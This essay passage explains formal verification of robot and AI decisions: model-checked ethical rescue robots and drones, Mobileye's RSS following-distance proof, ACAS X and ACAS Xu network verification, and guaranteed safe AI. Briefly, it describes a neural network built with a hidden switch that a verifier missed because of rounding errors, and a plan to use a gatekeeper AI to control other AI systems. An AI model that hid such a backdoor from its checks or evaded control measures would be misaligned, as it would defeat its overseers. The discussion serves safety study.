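Even someone who had read all of A's program could not have predicted the result of a particular run without measuring the starting positions very precisely. After enough runs, they could have forecast the rate, but 33 runs leave a margin of error of about 17 percentage points around the 58%. The experiment established no limit, since even the perfect record with one human came from a modest number of runs in one arrangement.

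### How a model checker works

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) set out to establish such a limit. They rewrote the consequence engine in Java so that a model checker could search every possible run of it.

The search can finish only if the model has a finite number of states, but a real floor has infinitely many positions. (For programs in general, no checker can answer every such question.) The model therefore represents the arena as a five-by-five grid with the hole in the centre. The robot and two humans start in a column along one side. At each time step, the robot can move to any square, and each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

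They also wrote the decision rule in a stricter form. Let *h(a)* be the total danger score that the simulation predicts for the humans if the robot takes action *a*, and let *r(a)* be the score for the robot. The consequence engine keeps the actions with the lowest *h(a)* and, among those, the ones with the lowest *r(a)*. The robot then takes whichever remaining action brings it closest to its goal. Under this rule, the robot never accepts a higher danger score for the humans to lower its own score or get closer to its goal.

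The model checker proceeds roughly like this:

1. It begins with the starting state, which records where everyone is and what the robot's program has in memory.
2. It runs the robot's program to find out what the robot does in that state.
3. It works out everything the humans might do. Each of them either moves or stays, so one state can lead to four others.
4. It repeats this for each new state and skips any state it has already examined.
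5. If it finds a run that breaks the property it is checking, it stops and prints that run as a counterexample.
6. If it runs out of new states without finding one, the property holds for every run of the model.

Skipping repeated states saves a lot of computation. Ten time steps with four branches each make over a million different runs, but many of them pass through the same few arrangements of robot and humans. The search also covers unlikely runs as thoroughly as likely ones, whereas a tester who ran the simulation a thousand times might miss a run that occurs once in ten thousand.

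### What the check proved about the rescue

The main property concerns what the robot "believes". In this kind of program, a belief is just an entry in memory, such as that human 1 is in danger, and it can be wrong. Write *B(p)* for "the robot believes *p*" and □ for "at this moment and always afterwards". With simplified names, the property for human 1 is

*□( B(human 1 is in danger) and B(there is a safe path to human 1) → □ not B(human 1 has fallen) )*.

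Dennis and colleagues proved that if the robot ever believes that human 1 is in danger and that it can safely reach them, it will never afterwards believe that human 1 has fallen into the hole. They proved the same property for human 2, and also proved that the robot always reached its goal.

They could not prove that no human ever falls, because this is false in the model. In some runs, human 2 stands one step from the hole, and the hole lies on the straight line between the robot and human 2, so the robot would fall in before reaching human 2.

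To find out how often this happens, they exported the model to PRISM, a checker that computes probabilities. Human 1 never falls, and Human 2 falls with probability 0.71875, or 23/32.

This high death rate does not contradict the proved property, which covers only humans the robot can reach. The robot's first move puts human 2 out of reach. It cannot get to its goal in one step, so it goes to the far corner, the nearest square to the goal that it can safely reach, and from there the hole often blocks its way to human 2. Nobody is in danger yet, so every option scores the same for the humans and the robot chooses by distance to the goal. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the robot considers only one action at a time and can't predict that a harmless move now may leave it with only bad options later.

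They had also expected that they might fail to prove the property for both humans, because a robot can't save two people at once. But whenever both humans were in danger, human 2 was out of reach, so the property required the robot to save only human 1. The proof is valid, but it depends partly on a coincidence of the layout, and the result would have been different if the robot had chosen at random between equally good first moves.

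### Why the grid and the laboratory disagreed

In the laboratory, A failed to save anyone in 14 of 33 runs, but in the model the robot saves human 1 every time. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the model's crude grid, in which the robot can reach any point in a single step. The humans in the model also move or wait at random, while the e-pucks in the laboratory drove steadily towards the hole.

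A robot that crosses the whole grid in one step cannot lose time by turning back and forth. Even a thorough model check therefore couldn't have revealed this dithering, the most important failure in the physical experiment. A finer grid with slower robots might have shown it, but researchers would have had to suspect that speed mattered, and they learned this from watching real robots.

The two robots also ran different programs. The e-puck ran a Python program that used a weighted sum, while the model checker examined a Java program with a strict order of priorities. So even a perfect model of the arena would not have shown that the proof applied to the e-puck.

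### Checking the decision component alone

Dennis and colleagues then removed the grid and examined the consequence engine by itself. They gave it four unnamed actions, and for each one the test environment predicted some combination of four harms: a human falls, the robot falls, a human is in a collision, and the robot is in a collision. That makes 16 combinations per action and 65,536 for all four actions together, and the model checker checked them all.

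They proved that the engine selects an action that it predicts will drop a human into the hole only if it predicts the same for every other action. They also proved that it selects an action that drops the robot only if each alternative would drop the robot too, drop a human or make a human collide with something. These proofs confirm that the engine applies its priorities in the intended order.

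The result applies wherever someone installs the engine, whatever the shape of the room and however people move, but it depends on the predictions, which can be wrong. In slides from 2015, Fisher says that checking a decision program this way verifies "not what system does, but what it tries to do", along with its reasons for trying.

In a follow-up, *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues used two walking NAO robots, about the height of a toddler, and took Asimov's three laws as a stand-in for real ethics. They wrote the decision component in Python as a set of beliefs and rules, and an automatic converter turned it into a form the model checker could read, which left less room for the checked program to differ from the one on the robot. In the physical trials, the robot's estimate of how long it would take to walk to the meeting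 point was wrong, and it arrived from the side, but it kept recalculating and still stopped the other robot in time.

When the component chose between two possible tasks, the check examined 1,192 states in less than a minute. With three tasks, the researchers gave up after a week. They then assumed that comparisons are consistent, so that if task 1 keeps the human safer than task 2, and task 2 safer than task 3, task 1 must also keep the human safer than task 3. This ruled out many impossible cases, but 1.7 million states remained and each property took about three days to check. In the trials with a human in danger, the robot compared five options, two more than the check covered. Bremner and colleagues consider three sufficient, since their software adds three rescue options when the ordinary ones are too dangerous for the human.

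Engineers can avoid the conversion step by writing the decision component in a language made for this purpose. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends this for robots in dangerous places. In the language it uses as an example, the model checker examines the same code that the robot will run. The check happens beforehand, so it does not slow the robot down.

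### An aircraft with no acceptable plan

The rescue robot always had some action to choose, and its designers had scored every outcome. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) looks at an unmanned aircraft that runs out of lawful options. Pilots have to follow the Rules of the Air, but people expect them to break a rule when a life depends on it. The researchers wanted the aircraft to do this too, but only when it had no better option.

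The aircraft normally uses plans that its designers have checked against the Rules. If no plan fits the situation, or all of them have failed, it gets new routes from a separate planning program. The planner labels each route with the ethical concerns that the route might violate, such as "do not collide with people". The designers rank the concerns, with higher numbers for graver violations. In one scenario, the aircraft is short of fuel and has three places to land.

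| Landing site | Ranks of the concerns it violates |
|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Field with people in it | 5, 2 |
| Empty public road | 4, 2 |

The aircraft compares the gravest violations first, so the field with people is the worst option. The other two sites tie at rank 4 because both risk damaging critical infrastructure. The power lines add a rank 3 violation, so the aircraft lands on the road.

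The ranking ignores how likely or how extensive a violation is. It treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting one person in a field as equal to a near certainty of hitting fifty, and it places both below certainly cutting the power to a hospital in order of preference. A human pilot would consider these differences, though perhaps not consistently. The researchers chose a simple ranking partly because they wanted a model checker to be able to analyse the decisions.

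### What was proved about the aircraft

The formal check covered one scenario. An unknown aircraft is approaching head on, and the Rules require a right turn. The unmanned aircraft turns right, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner offers three ways out:

- turn left, which breaks the rule about turning right (rank 2);
- return to base, which risks a collision with an aircraft (rank 4);
- make an emergency landing, which breaks the rule about staying above 500 feet (rank 2) and risks hitting something on the ground (rank 3) or an aircraft (rank 4).

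In the model, the intruder could appear or disappear at any point, and each plan could succeed or fail. The model checker examined 54 states and took less than half a minute for each of four properties. Number the concerns *φ₁* (the right-turn rule), *φ₂* (the 500-foot rule), *φ₃* (objects on the ground) and *φ₄* (other aircraft). The properties then have the form

*□( B(the chosen plan violates φₖ) → B(every untried plan violates at least one of φₖ, …, φ₄) )*

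for *k* = 1, 2, 3 and 4. For example, the aircraft never chooses a plan that it believes might hit another aircraft unless it believes the same of every plan it has not yet tried.

This is a strong result for a program that has to break rules, but it is slightly weaker than a proof that the aircraft always takes the best plan. If the left turn had failed and the aircraft chose the emergency landing over the return to base, it would still satisfy all four properties, because both plans risk hitting an aircraft, even though the landing violates two further concerns. The program actually chooses the return to base, and Dennis and colleagues note that similar properties can establish that it always takes the most ethical option.

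The result concerns only what the program believes, so it does not rule out landing on a cyclist whom the planner has missed. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), an extended version of the work, makes this explicit by claiming that the program executes the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

The result also depends on a ranking that people supplied, including the judgement that hitting a person is worse than hitting a power line. The researchers assumed that designers know every type of situation the aircraft can be in, such as taxiing or cruising, and write a ranking for each. They also wrote the planner's output by hand for the three scenarios. The "unforeseen" circumstances of the title are therefore ones in which the aircraft has no ready plan, although its designers have already considered the harms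 that might follow.

### The model and the world

Philosophers and computer scientists debated the limits of such proofs long before anyone applied them to robots. *The Limits of Correctness*, a 1985 essay by the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, opens with a false alarm from 1960, when an American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland detected the moon rising and reported a large Soviet missile attack. The program may have handled its data exactly as its designers specified, but nobody had included the moon among the things the radar might detect. Smith argued that a proof of correctness can show that a program fits a description of the world, but no proof can show that the description is accurate.

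Another philosopher, James Fetzer, argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that a proof can be certain about a program as a mathematical object, but not about the program running on a physical computer. Running a program is a causal process, in which a chip can overheat or a wire can break, and people can learn about such processes only by observing them. His article caused an angry dispute, but it is hard to deny that engineers need measurements as well as proofs to know what a machine will do.

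In *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, Luckcuck (2021) calls the difference between designers' models of the environment and the real world the "reality gap". He considers the environment arguably the biggest challenge outside the robot itself. But he cites a study in which a simulation with little detail could reproduce all but one of the 33 faults a robot had shown in field tests. A crude model is often enough to reveal a fault in the program's logic, but a fault that depends on timing or friction, as A's dithering did, needs a model that includes them.

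Engineers can also check the assumptions of a proof while the robot is operating. Bremner and colleagues point to a method in which a runtime monitor detects when the robot's surroundings violate an assumption used in the proof. From then on, the proof no longer covers the robot's behavior, and the robot can react accordingly. The monitor can only check assumptions that somebody wrote down, and nobody at Thule had written down the assumption that every large echo comes from a missile.

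### Who writes the property

A proof is also only as good as the property it proves. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a smart home program that was supposed to get people out in a fire. At night it would have to turn on the lights first so that they could see. The program followed the doctrine of double effect, an idea from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad consequences. Among other things, the doctrine forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one.

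The researchers had given people's safety a value of +10 and the lights a value of −1, because lights use electricity. Nobody intended these values to prevent an evacuation, but the program ruled it out because the lights were now both a bad consequence and people's means of escape, which the doctrine does not allow.

Each part of this specification looks sensible, and the people living in the house might well have approved it. Dennis and Fisher argue from this case that approval by the people affected can't replace verification. The team found it hard to agree on what to change. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a later effect of the lights instead of a means of escape.

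They divide the provable properties of ethical programs into two groups. The first concerns whether the program applies its ethical rules correctly, which is what the proofs about the consequence engine show. The second concerns whether the rules themselves are right, which is tested by fixing the correct answer in a particular scenario and checking that the program gives it. In the smart home, this would mean proving that the program always evacuates people in a fire, by day or by night. In the 2016 work on the aircraft, researchers checked every combination of four landing sites to confirm, for instance, that the aircraft used a public road only if no empty field was available.

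A misprint in the 2013 aircraft paper shows why both are useful. In one scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. According to the text, damaging the aircraft itself is the mildest violation and hitting a manned aircraft is the gravest, but the printed code reverses the ranks. A program that applied the paper's comparison rule to these ranks would steer towards the manned aircraft to avoid driving over runway lights. The researchers report that their aircraft turned left, over the lights, so the error is probably only in print. But a proof that the program always picks the mildest option by its own ranking would succeed with either order. To catch the mistake, someone has to write a property that correctly treats hitting the manned aircraft as worse than driving over the lights.

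The property for the rescue robot has a similar slip. In the 2015 paper, the first bracket closes before the arrow, so the formula, read strictly, covers only runs in which the human is in danger and reachable at every moment. No such run exists, because the robot can't detect any danger until the humans have moved, so even a robot that never helped anyone would satisfy the formula. The surrounding text suggests that the researchers meant the version given earlier, but a model checker tests the formula as written, and a successful check looks the same whether or not the property is empty.

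Someone may also supply bad priorities on purpose. Winfield and a colleague built a robot that points to the correct one of two buttons when a person is about to press the wrong one. In Robohub's *the dark side of ethical robots*, Winfield reports that changing one line of code makes the robot competitive or aggressive. A proof that the robot always takes the action with the highest score would hold for both the helpful and the aggressive version.

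*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation of Risk-Based Ethical Decision Making* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) checks ethical rules that involve degrees, such as "if the risk is high". It converts the rules into a network that shows which ones feed into which others, then searches the network for missing rules, contradictions, circular reasoning and duplicates. The search could find a rule that depends on a fact no other rule or input supplies. It would not catch a reversed ranking, because such a ranking is complete and free of contradictions. Dyoub and Lisi also observe that most research on ethical machines still includes only an informal evaluation or none.

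*Formal Raising* (2026) describes two further projects that build on deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Priya and Rao combine it with statements about time to verify requirements such as fairness over the whole course of a system's behaviour. Ghosh and Smith label each action in a model as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and then apply model checking. *Formal Raising* itself proposes repeating such checks throughout a system's development. With these methods, engineers can state more kinds of ethical requirement exactly, but people still have to decide which actions to label forbidden.

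### Why nobody can check a pilot this way

Supporters of formal verification can accept all these limits and reply that we have no comparable proofs about people. Dennis and colleagues argue in the 2013 aircraft paper that society has to assume a pilot does not intend to commit murder and will break the Rules of the Air to save a life, because human behaviour is opaque and extremely difficult to determine in advance. By contrast, engineers can inspect a program's decisions and design them to meet a requirement.

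An examiner can put a pilot through perhaps a few dozen emergencies in a simulator. A model checker can return a program to exactly the same state thousands of times and change one fact each time, but the examiner cannot do this with the pilot. Each trial would also change how he reacts to the next, as in the driving studies. The result would apply only to him, while a proof about the aircraft's program applies to every unaltered copy. Luckcuck calls it a wasted opportunity if engineers don't examine how an autonomous system makes its decisions, and thinks this matters especially when they have to compare the system with a qualified human operator.

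The difference persists after an accident. Bremner and colleagues gave their robot an "ethical black box", which records its beliefs, the options it compared and the rule it applied, with a timestamp for each. The investigators of the *Vincennes* had no such record of what the crew believed.

A proof about decisions might not have prevented that disaster, though, because a verified program with the crew's false belief and the same priorities would have fired too. Such a proof establishes what the robot will choose *if* it has certain beliefs, which is often easier to predict than the beliefs themselves, in people too. Almost any pilot who believes that one field is full of people and the road is empty will land on the road. No one can prove that a particular pilot will do this, and a few might panic, but there is usually more uncertainty about what the pilot or the program will believe in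 an emergency.

The premise that engineers can establish a robot's conduct beforehand is therefore well supported for one component, which ranks options by written rules. That component does differ from people in this respect. But people can sometimes question a belief that a program would simply act on. In 1960, officers doubted the report from Thule partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The warning system did not take his travels as an input, so even an exhaustive check of its decision rules would not have included them.

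## Proofs about physical motion and learned controllers

The proofs about the rescue robot and the unmanned aircraft concerned what a program chooses, given its beliefs. A car that correctly decides to brake can still hit something if its tyres slip or it was following too closely. Engineers can also prove limits on motion, because physics describes braking and turning well enough. Proofs about trained networks are harder because the networks contain no written rules for a model checker to analyse.

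### A following distance with a proof

The best-known proof about driving comes from Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance systems. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) wanted a proof because they thought it was impractical to show safety by counting miles driven. They aimed for one death per billion hours of driving, and estimated that a company would need to drive about 30 billion miles to show that its cars met that target.

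They called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It doesn't promise that a car will never be in a crash, since a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop its neighbours from driving into it. The promise is that the car will never cause one. RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics, and the simplest rule is not to hit someone from behind. For two cars travelling the same way in one lane, the smallest safe gap is

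*d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B*,

or zero if this comes out negative. The symbols are:

- *v*, the speed of the rear car, and *u*, the speed of the front car;
- *ρ*, the time the rear car takes to respond;
- *a*, the most it might accelerate during that time;
- *b*, the least it will brake afterwards;
- *B*, the most the front car might brake.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds. The third is the rear car's braking distance, and the last is the front car's.

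Suppose both cars are doing 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The rear car responds in 0.5 seconds, might accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared, and brakes at 4 or more. The front car brakes at no more than 8. Then

*d* = 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43 metres.

If a wet road reduces the rear car's braking to 3 m/s², the third term rises to 77 metres and the safe gap increases to about 62 metres.

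The proof that a car using this rule never hits the car ahead goes roughly like this:

1. While the gap is larger than *d*, the car may drive as it likes.
2. When the gap shrinks to *d*, the car has *ρ* seconds to respond and must then brake at *b* or harder.
3. By the definition of *d*, it will stop in time even if the front car brakes at *B* until it stands still.
4. Either the gap becomes safe again first, or the car stops and waits until the gap is safe. In both cases it is back at step 1.

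This argument covers every combination of speeds and gaps. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) repeated it in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving objects, so the argument no longer depends on people checking the algebra correctly.

The rule also doesn't restrict how the car drives while the gap is safe, so a learned controller can drive. Engineers need a proof only for the simple braking response that takes over. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes such a design, in which a runtime monitor hands control to the simpler program when the RSS condition fails.

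The formula also applies to human drivers. With a response time of 1.5 seconds and the other values unchanged, the safe gap on the dry road is about 83 metres, and a person who always kept that gap and responded in time would have the same guarantee. *Vision Zero* (2019), by the Mobileye researchers, proposes a version for cars with human drivers, in which the car brakes by itself if the driver gets too close. The robot has an advantage because engineers can build the rule into it, whereas nobody can prove that a tired driver will follow it.

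### When the assumptions fail

The guarantee depends on the numbers that go into it, and if they are wrong, a car whose program follows the rule perfectly can still crash. If the front car has unusually good brakes and slows at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, it stops in 20 metres instead of 25. A car following 43 metres behind then needs 5 more metres than it has to stop, and hits the front car at about 23 km/h. If the road is wet and the rear car still keeps the dry-road gap, it can hit the front car at about 39 km/h.

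*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) lists many ways this can happen. The rear car's brakes may be worn, hot or wet from a puddle. A boulder may fall in front of the leading car and stop it faster than any brakes could. The leading car may swerve to reveal a much slower one, or another car may cut in too close. The sensors also make errors, and there is always some chance that a run of bad readings will cause a crash.

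Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula can miss a collision that happens while both cars are still braking, because it compares only where they stop. Suppose a rear car travelling at 30 metres per second brakes at 8 metres per second squared, and a front car travelling at 20 brakes at only 3. If the rear car takes half a second to respond and does not accelerate in that time, the formula gives a safe gap of under 5 metres. But the rear car closes by almost 19 metres before their speeds match, so it would hit the front car before reaching its calculated stopping point. The Mobileye proof excludes this case by assuming that the front car can brake harder than the rear one, but the case can happen in real traffic. Koopman and colleagues added a term that corrects the formula.

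Assuming the worst case for everything would make the proof more reliable but the car nearly useless. For two cars at 90 km/h, Koopman and colleagues calculate a gap of about 40 metres when both have good grip. If the rear car is on ice and the front one is not, the gap rises to almost 700 metres. They suggest dividing the operational design domain into many small sets of conditions, such as flat dry road or a hill with patches of ice, and proving a safe distance for each. The car could still misidentify the conditions it is in. They concede that this may look like just moving the uncertainty, but a car that correctly identifies a dry road can at least keep a normal distance.

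Mobileye's researchers had already accepted much of this. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that if the front car brakes harder than assumed, the "proof breaks and there might be an accident". They add that if the front car's braking had no assumed limit, the rear car would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. They propose that regulators set the values, with different ones for wet roads, ice and snow. Intel, which owned Mobileye and employed Weast, paid for Koopman's analysis, so the two groups were not really opponents.

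If a regulator sets the maximum braking at 8, a car that hits a car in front braking harder than that has kept to the rule and is not to blame under RSS. That may be a sensible way to divide responsibility, but people in both cars can still be hurt. The proof establishes a limit, in the sense used earlier, for every situation in a set *S*, and the braking values determine which situations belong to *S*.

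### Safe regions in the air

Aircraft have more room than cars and fewer things to hit, so proofs about their motion can cover more of what matters. ACAS X, the collision avoidance system that engineers stress-tested in simulation, gives the pilot vertical instructions such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute". It chooses them using a huge table of scores that a computer calculated by weighing the risk of a near collision against the nuisance of too many alerts. Nobody wrote the individual entries, so in this respect the table resembles a learned controller.

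Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, first worked out where each instruction is safe instead of trying to prove the table correct directly. They modelled the near-collision zone, 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, as a puck around the aircraft that the other aircraft (the intruder) must not enter. If the pilot follows a climb instruction, the aircraft stays on or above a path that curves upwards and then climbs steadily. An intruder that stays beside or below the puck at every point along this path is safe.

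In symbols, let *r* be the horizontal distance to an approaching intruder, *c* the closing speed, *h* the intruder's height relative to the aircraft's starting height, and *p(t)* the height of the lowest permitted path after *t* seconds. For an intruder that keeps its height, the climb is safe if, at every future time *t*,

*|r − ct| > 500* or *h − p(t) < −100*.

For example, an aircraft in level flight is told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. At the assumed acceleration of a quarter of gravity, it reaches that speed after about 3 seconds and has risen 100 feet after about 5.6. If an intruder at the same height is closing at 800 feet per second, the intruder has to be at least 4,900 feet (1.5 km) away when the climb starts. If the pilot flies level for 5 seconds before responding, the minimum distance increases to about 8,900 feet (2.7 km).

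The researchers used the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove that no near collision can occur if every instruction meets its safety condition. The proof covers a continuous range of positions and speeds, whereas the model checker for the rescue robot needed a grid. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) estimates that people spent hundreds of hours on the proof, and offers a method that automatically derives the explicit boundary of a safe region.

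This proof also depends on how a person acts under stress. It covers only pilots who start to comply within 5 seconds and accelerate at least as hard as specified. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, one crew received an instruction to climb from the older system, TCAS, and an instruction to descend from an air traffic controller. They descended and hit a cargo plane whose own system had issued an instruction to descend, and 71 people died. A proof about TCAS instructions would not have covered that flight, because the crew did not follow the instruction to climb.

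### What the comparison found

Jeannin and colleagues then compared the safe regions with the table's instruction at each of its 648,591,384,375 points. They called a point a counterexample if the table's instruction failed the safety condition and another available instruction would have met it. When they assumed a 3-second delay by the pilot, about 15 billion points, or 2.3%, were counterexamples.

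The other 97.7% include points where no instruction met the condition, for instance because the aircraft were already too close, so not all of them were safe. Many of the counterexamples were not really dangerous, because the analysis assumed that the pilot would follow the first instruction forever, whereas ACAS X often begins with a mild instruction and strengthens it later.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, allowed for one later correction. This left between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples, depending on how quickly and sharply they assumed the pilot would respond. They passed these cases to the designers for further testing.

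In one of the earlier counterexamples, a fault of this kind creates a danger of collision. An aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute. An intruder 600 feet above it and 4,000 feet ahead is descending at 1,500 feet per minute, and they are closing at 200 feet per second. If neither changes course, the aircraft will be about 560 feet above the intruder when they pass 20 seconds later. But the table's instruction is "do not climb". If the pilot obeys at once, the aircraft levels off after rising about 70 feet while the intruder descends 500, so they pass with only about 30 feet between them unless a later instruction corrects the first.

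The ACAS X team had found this behaviour independently through simulation and was already correcting it. Another counterexample of the same kind led the designers to improve how the system estimates timing. Neither fault required an unusual situation, and engineers found both before the system entered service. This is good evidence that engineers can establish in advance how a robot will behave, or at least find where its behaviour is wrong.

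The comparison was still incomplete, and Jeannin and colleagues call it a thorough test of the table, "not a verification". In flight, ACAS X blends the scores of neighbouring points, and the instruction with the best blended score may not be the best at any of them. The comparison also assumed that the positions of both aircraft were known perfectly and that the intruder flew in a straight line. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) relaxes the straight-line assumption by treating the encounter as a game in which the intruder's pilot also makes decisions.

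### Checking a neural network

ACAS Xu, a version for unmanned aircraft, directs the aircraft to turn rather than climb or descend. Its score table was about two gigabytes, too large for some aircraft computers, so engineers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate it. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove properties of these prototype networks.

Each network takes in facts such as the speed and course of both aircraft and produces a score for each instruction. It has 300 internal ReLU nodes. A ReLU node adds up weighted values from the previous layer and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is negative. If we know which nodes output zero, the rest of the network is ordinary linear algebra.

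A tiny network shows how this helps. It takes one number *x*, has two nodes with the values *p = max(0, x)* and *q = max(0, −x)*, and outputs *y = p − q*. To prove that *y* never exceeds 1 when *x* is between 0 and 1, a solver looks for a violation:

1. If *p* is positive and *q* is zero, then *y = x*. A violation would need *x* to be above 1, which the range forbids.
2. If *q* is positive, then *x* is negative, which the range also forbids.
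3. If both are zero, then *y* is zero, which is no violation.

No case contains a violation, so the claim holds for every number in the range. A network with 300 nodes could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, a 91-digit number. The method of Katz and colleagues avoids most of them by working with all the equations at once and splitting a node into cases only when necessary. It would still take impossibly long in the worst case, but it worked on networks about ten times as large as any verified before.

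They proved that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when an intruder is sufficiently close and on a collision course. They also proved that small disturbances to certain inputs do not change the network's instruction. Other checks in the study ended in a counterexample or ran out of time. The proofs were possible even though nobody can read the learned controller's rules from its weights.

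The earlier proofs about the networks' outputs were sound, but they did not prove that the aircraft would avoid collisions. The network gives an instruction, the aircraft turns, and its new position becomes part of the next input, so a series of instructions can lead to a crash even if each one satisfies every property that was checked. In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analyzed this whole loop for the ACAS Xu prototypes. They assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with instructions and an intruder that flies straight, and still found cases in which the aircraft collided.

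### Rounding errors

Many proofs about neural networks use exact real numbers, while computers round almost every result. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000 because the format has no room for the last digit. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0 instead of 1. Subtracting first would give the right answer, so the result can depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers.

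In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used rounding errors to find images that neural networks misclassified when run, even though a verifier had proved they would not. Dániel Zombori and colleagues went further and built a network with a hidden switch that a supposedly complete verifier failed to detect because of rounding errors in its own calculations.

Both groups were deliberately looking for failures. Ordinary rounding errors are tiny, so a network that satisfies a property by a wide margin is probably unaffected. Verifiers can also allow for rounding, though this takes more computation. Still, a proof should specify the arithmetic that the robot's chip will use, because a proof that assumes different arithmetic may not hold for the robot.

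### How far the methods scale

Since 2020 researchers have compared their verification tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Each tool receives a network, a property and a time limit, and has to prove the property or find a counterexample. In 2025 the tool α,β-CROWN won for the fifth year in a row. The competition still includes problems based on the ACAS Xu networks, and the best tools now solve most of these problems in seconds.

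Each of those networks has about 13,300 weights and other adjustable numbers. The competition has also included much larger networks, the largest being VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million. OpenVLA, an openly published network that controls robot arms, has about 7 billion, roughly 50 times as many as VGG-16 and 500,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. Robotaxi companies rarely publish the size of their networks. Nvidia has released a driving model with about 10 billion, though it intends carmakers to use it mainly to train smaller ones.

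The difference in size may shrink as the tools improve. The harder problem is what to prove. For an image classifier, the usual property is that if no pixel of a given photograph *x₀* changes by more than a small amount *ε*, the label stays the same:

for every image *x* with *|x − x₀| ≤ ε*, *label(x) = label(x₀)*.

This rules out some strange failures, but it applies only to images almost identical to *x₀*. If the camera moves half a metre to the left, nearly every pixel changes and the proof no longer applies. People want a proof that the network recognises every pedestrian, but that would require a pixel-level definition of a person, which nobody has managed to write. For ACAS Xu, by contrast, "close and on a collision course" is a simple range of distances and angles, so those proofs are useful for understanding what happens in flight.

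Luckcuck therefore recommends using learned components only for tasks that need them, such as vision, and leaving high-level decisions to rules that engineers can inspect. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* describes another approach, in which Sayan Mitra's team uses "perception contracts" to set bounds on how wrong a network's output may be. The team proves that the vehicle is safe as long as the errors stay within these bounds, then estimates statistically how often they do.

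### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and 15 colleagues proposed extending this kind of proof to AI in general, including systems far more capable than a collision avoidance program. They called the approach "guaranteed safe AI". It has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
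- a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

The ACAS X work already fits this pattern. Its world model consists of the equations of flight and the assumptions about the pilot, its specification is that no near collision occurs, and its verifier is the theorem prover. Weaker results, such as a proven upper bound on the probability of harm, would also count under the proposal. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that AI itself will help people write the models and proofs, which would otherwise take far too much work. A relatively simple checker could then confirm the proofs, so people would not have to trust the AI that produced them.

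Andrew Dickson objected later that year in an essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Like Smith in the 1980s, he argued that a proof about the real world is only as reliable as the model it is based on. Many of the threats that worry people, such as engineered viruses, have no adequate model, because nobody can simulate a human body in enough detail. Even a perfect model would need precise measurements of the starting conditions, which are often impossible to get. He also doubted that advances in AI would remove these obstacles soon enough to help.

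Supporters reply that a proof doesn't need a complete model of the world. To show that a bridge will stand, engineers assume more weight and wind than they expect, rather than predicting each lorry. RSS likewise assumes only a limit on how hard the driver ahead can brake, and doesn't predict what that driver will do. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses RSS as an example of what such proofs can achieve. A commenter suggested the more modest label "provable safety modulo assumptions", and the author adopted it.

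The reply is convincing for hazards with a natural worst case, such as braking, where tyre grip is limited. It is much less convincing for a toddler, a dog or a rider on a new kind of electric scooter. We can put an upper bound on how fast a toddler runs, but a car that assumes every toddler on the pavement will run into the road at any moment can hardly drive down a street. A household robot is harder still, because "do no harm in the kitchen" has no agreed specification, let alone a model that covers knives, hot oil and nut allergies. Dickson's objections therefore leave the proofs about following distance and aircraft largely intact, but they are serious for the general-purpose robots that rely most on learning.

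The largest public attempt to build such a system is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency chose Dalrymple to direct. Its original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that checks another AI's actions against a world model and a specification, and to try it in limited areas such as running an electricity grid. In January 2026 Dalrymple told the Guardian that people should not assume advanced AI systems are reliable, because the science needed to establish this was unlikely to arrive in time given the economic pressure. He thought the next best option was to control the systems and limit the damage they could do.

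## Whether some decisions can never be checked in advance

Dalrymple doubted that the science for checking advanced AI would arrive in time. Some computer scientists and philosophers go further and argue that nobody will ever be able to check certain decisions in advance. They rely on theorems on what one computer program can determine about another.

### The halting problem

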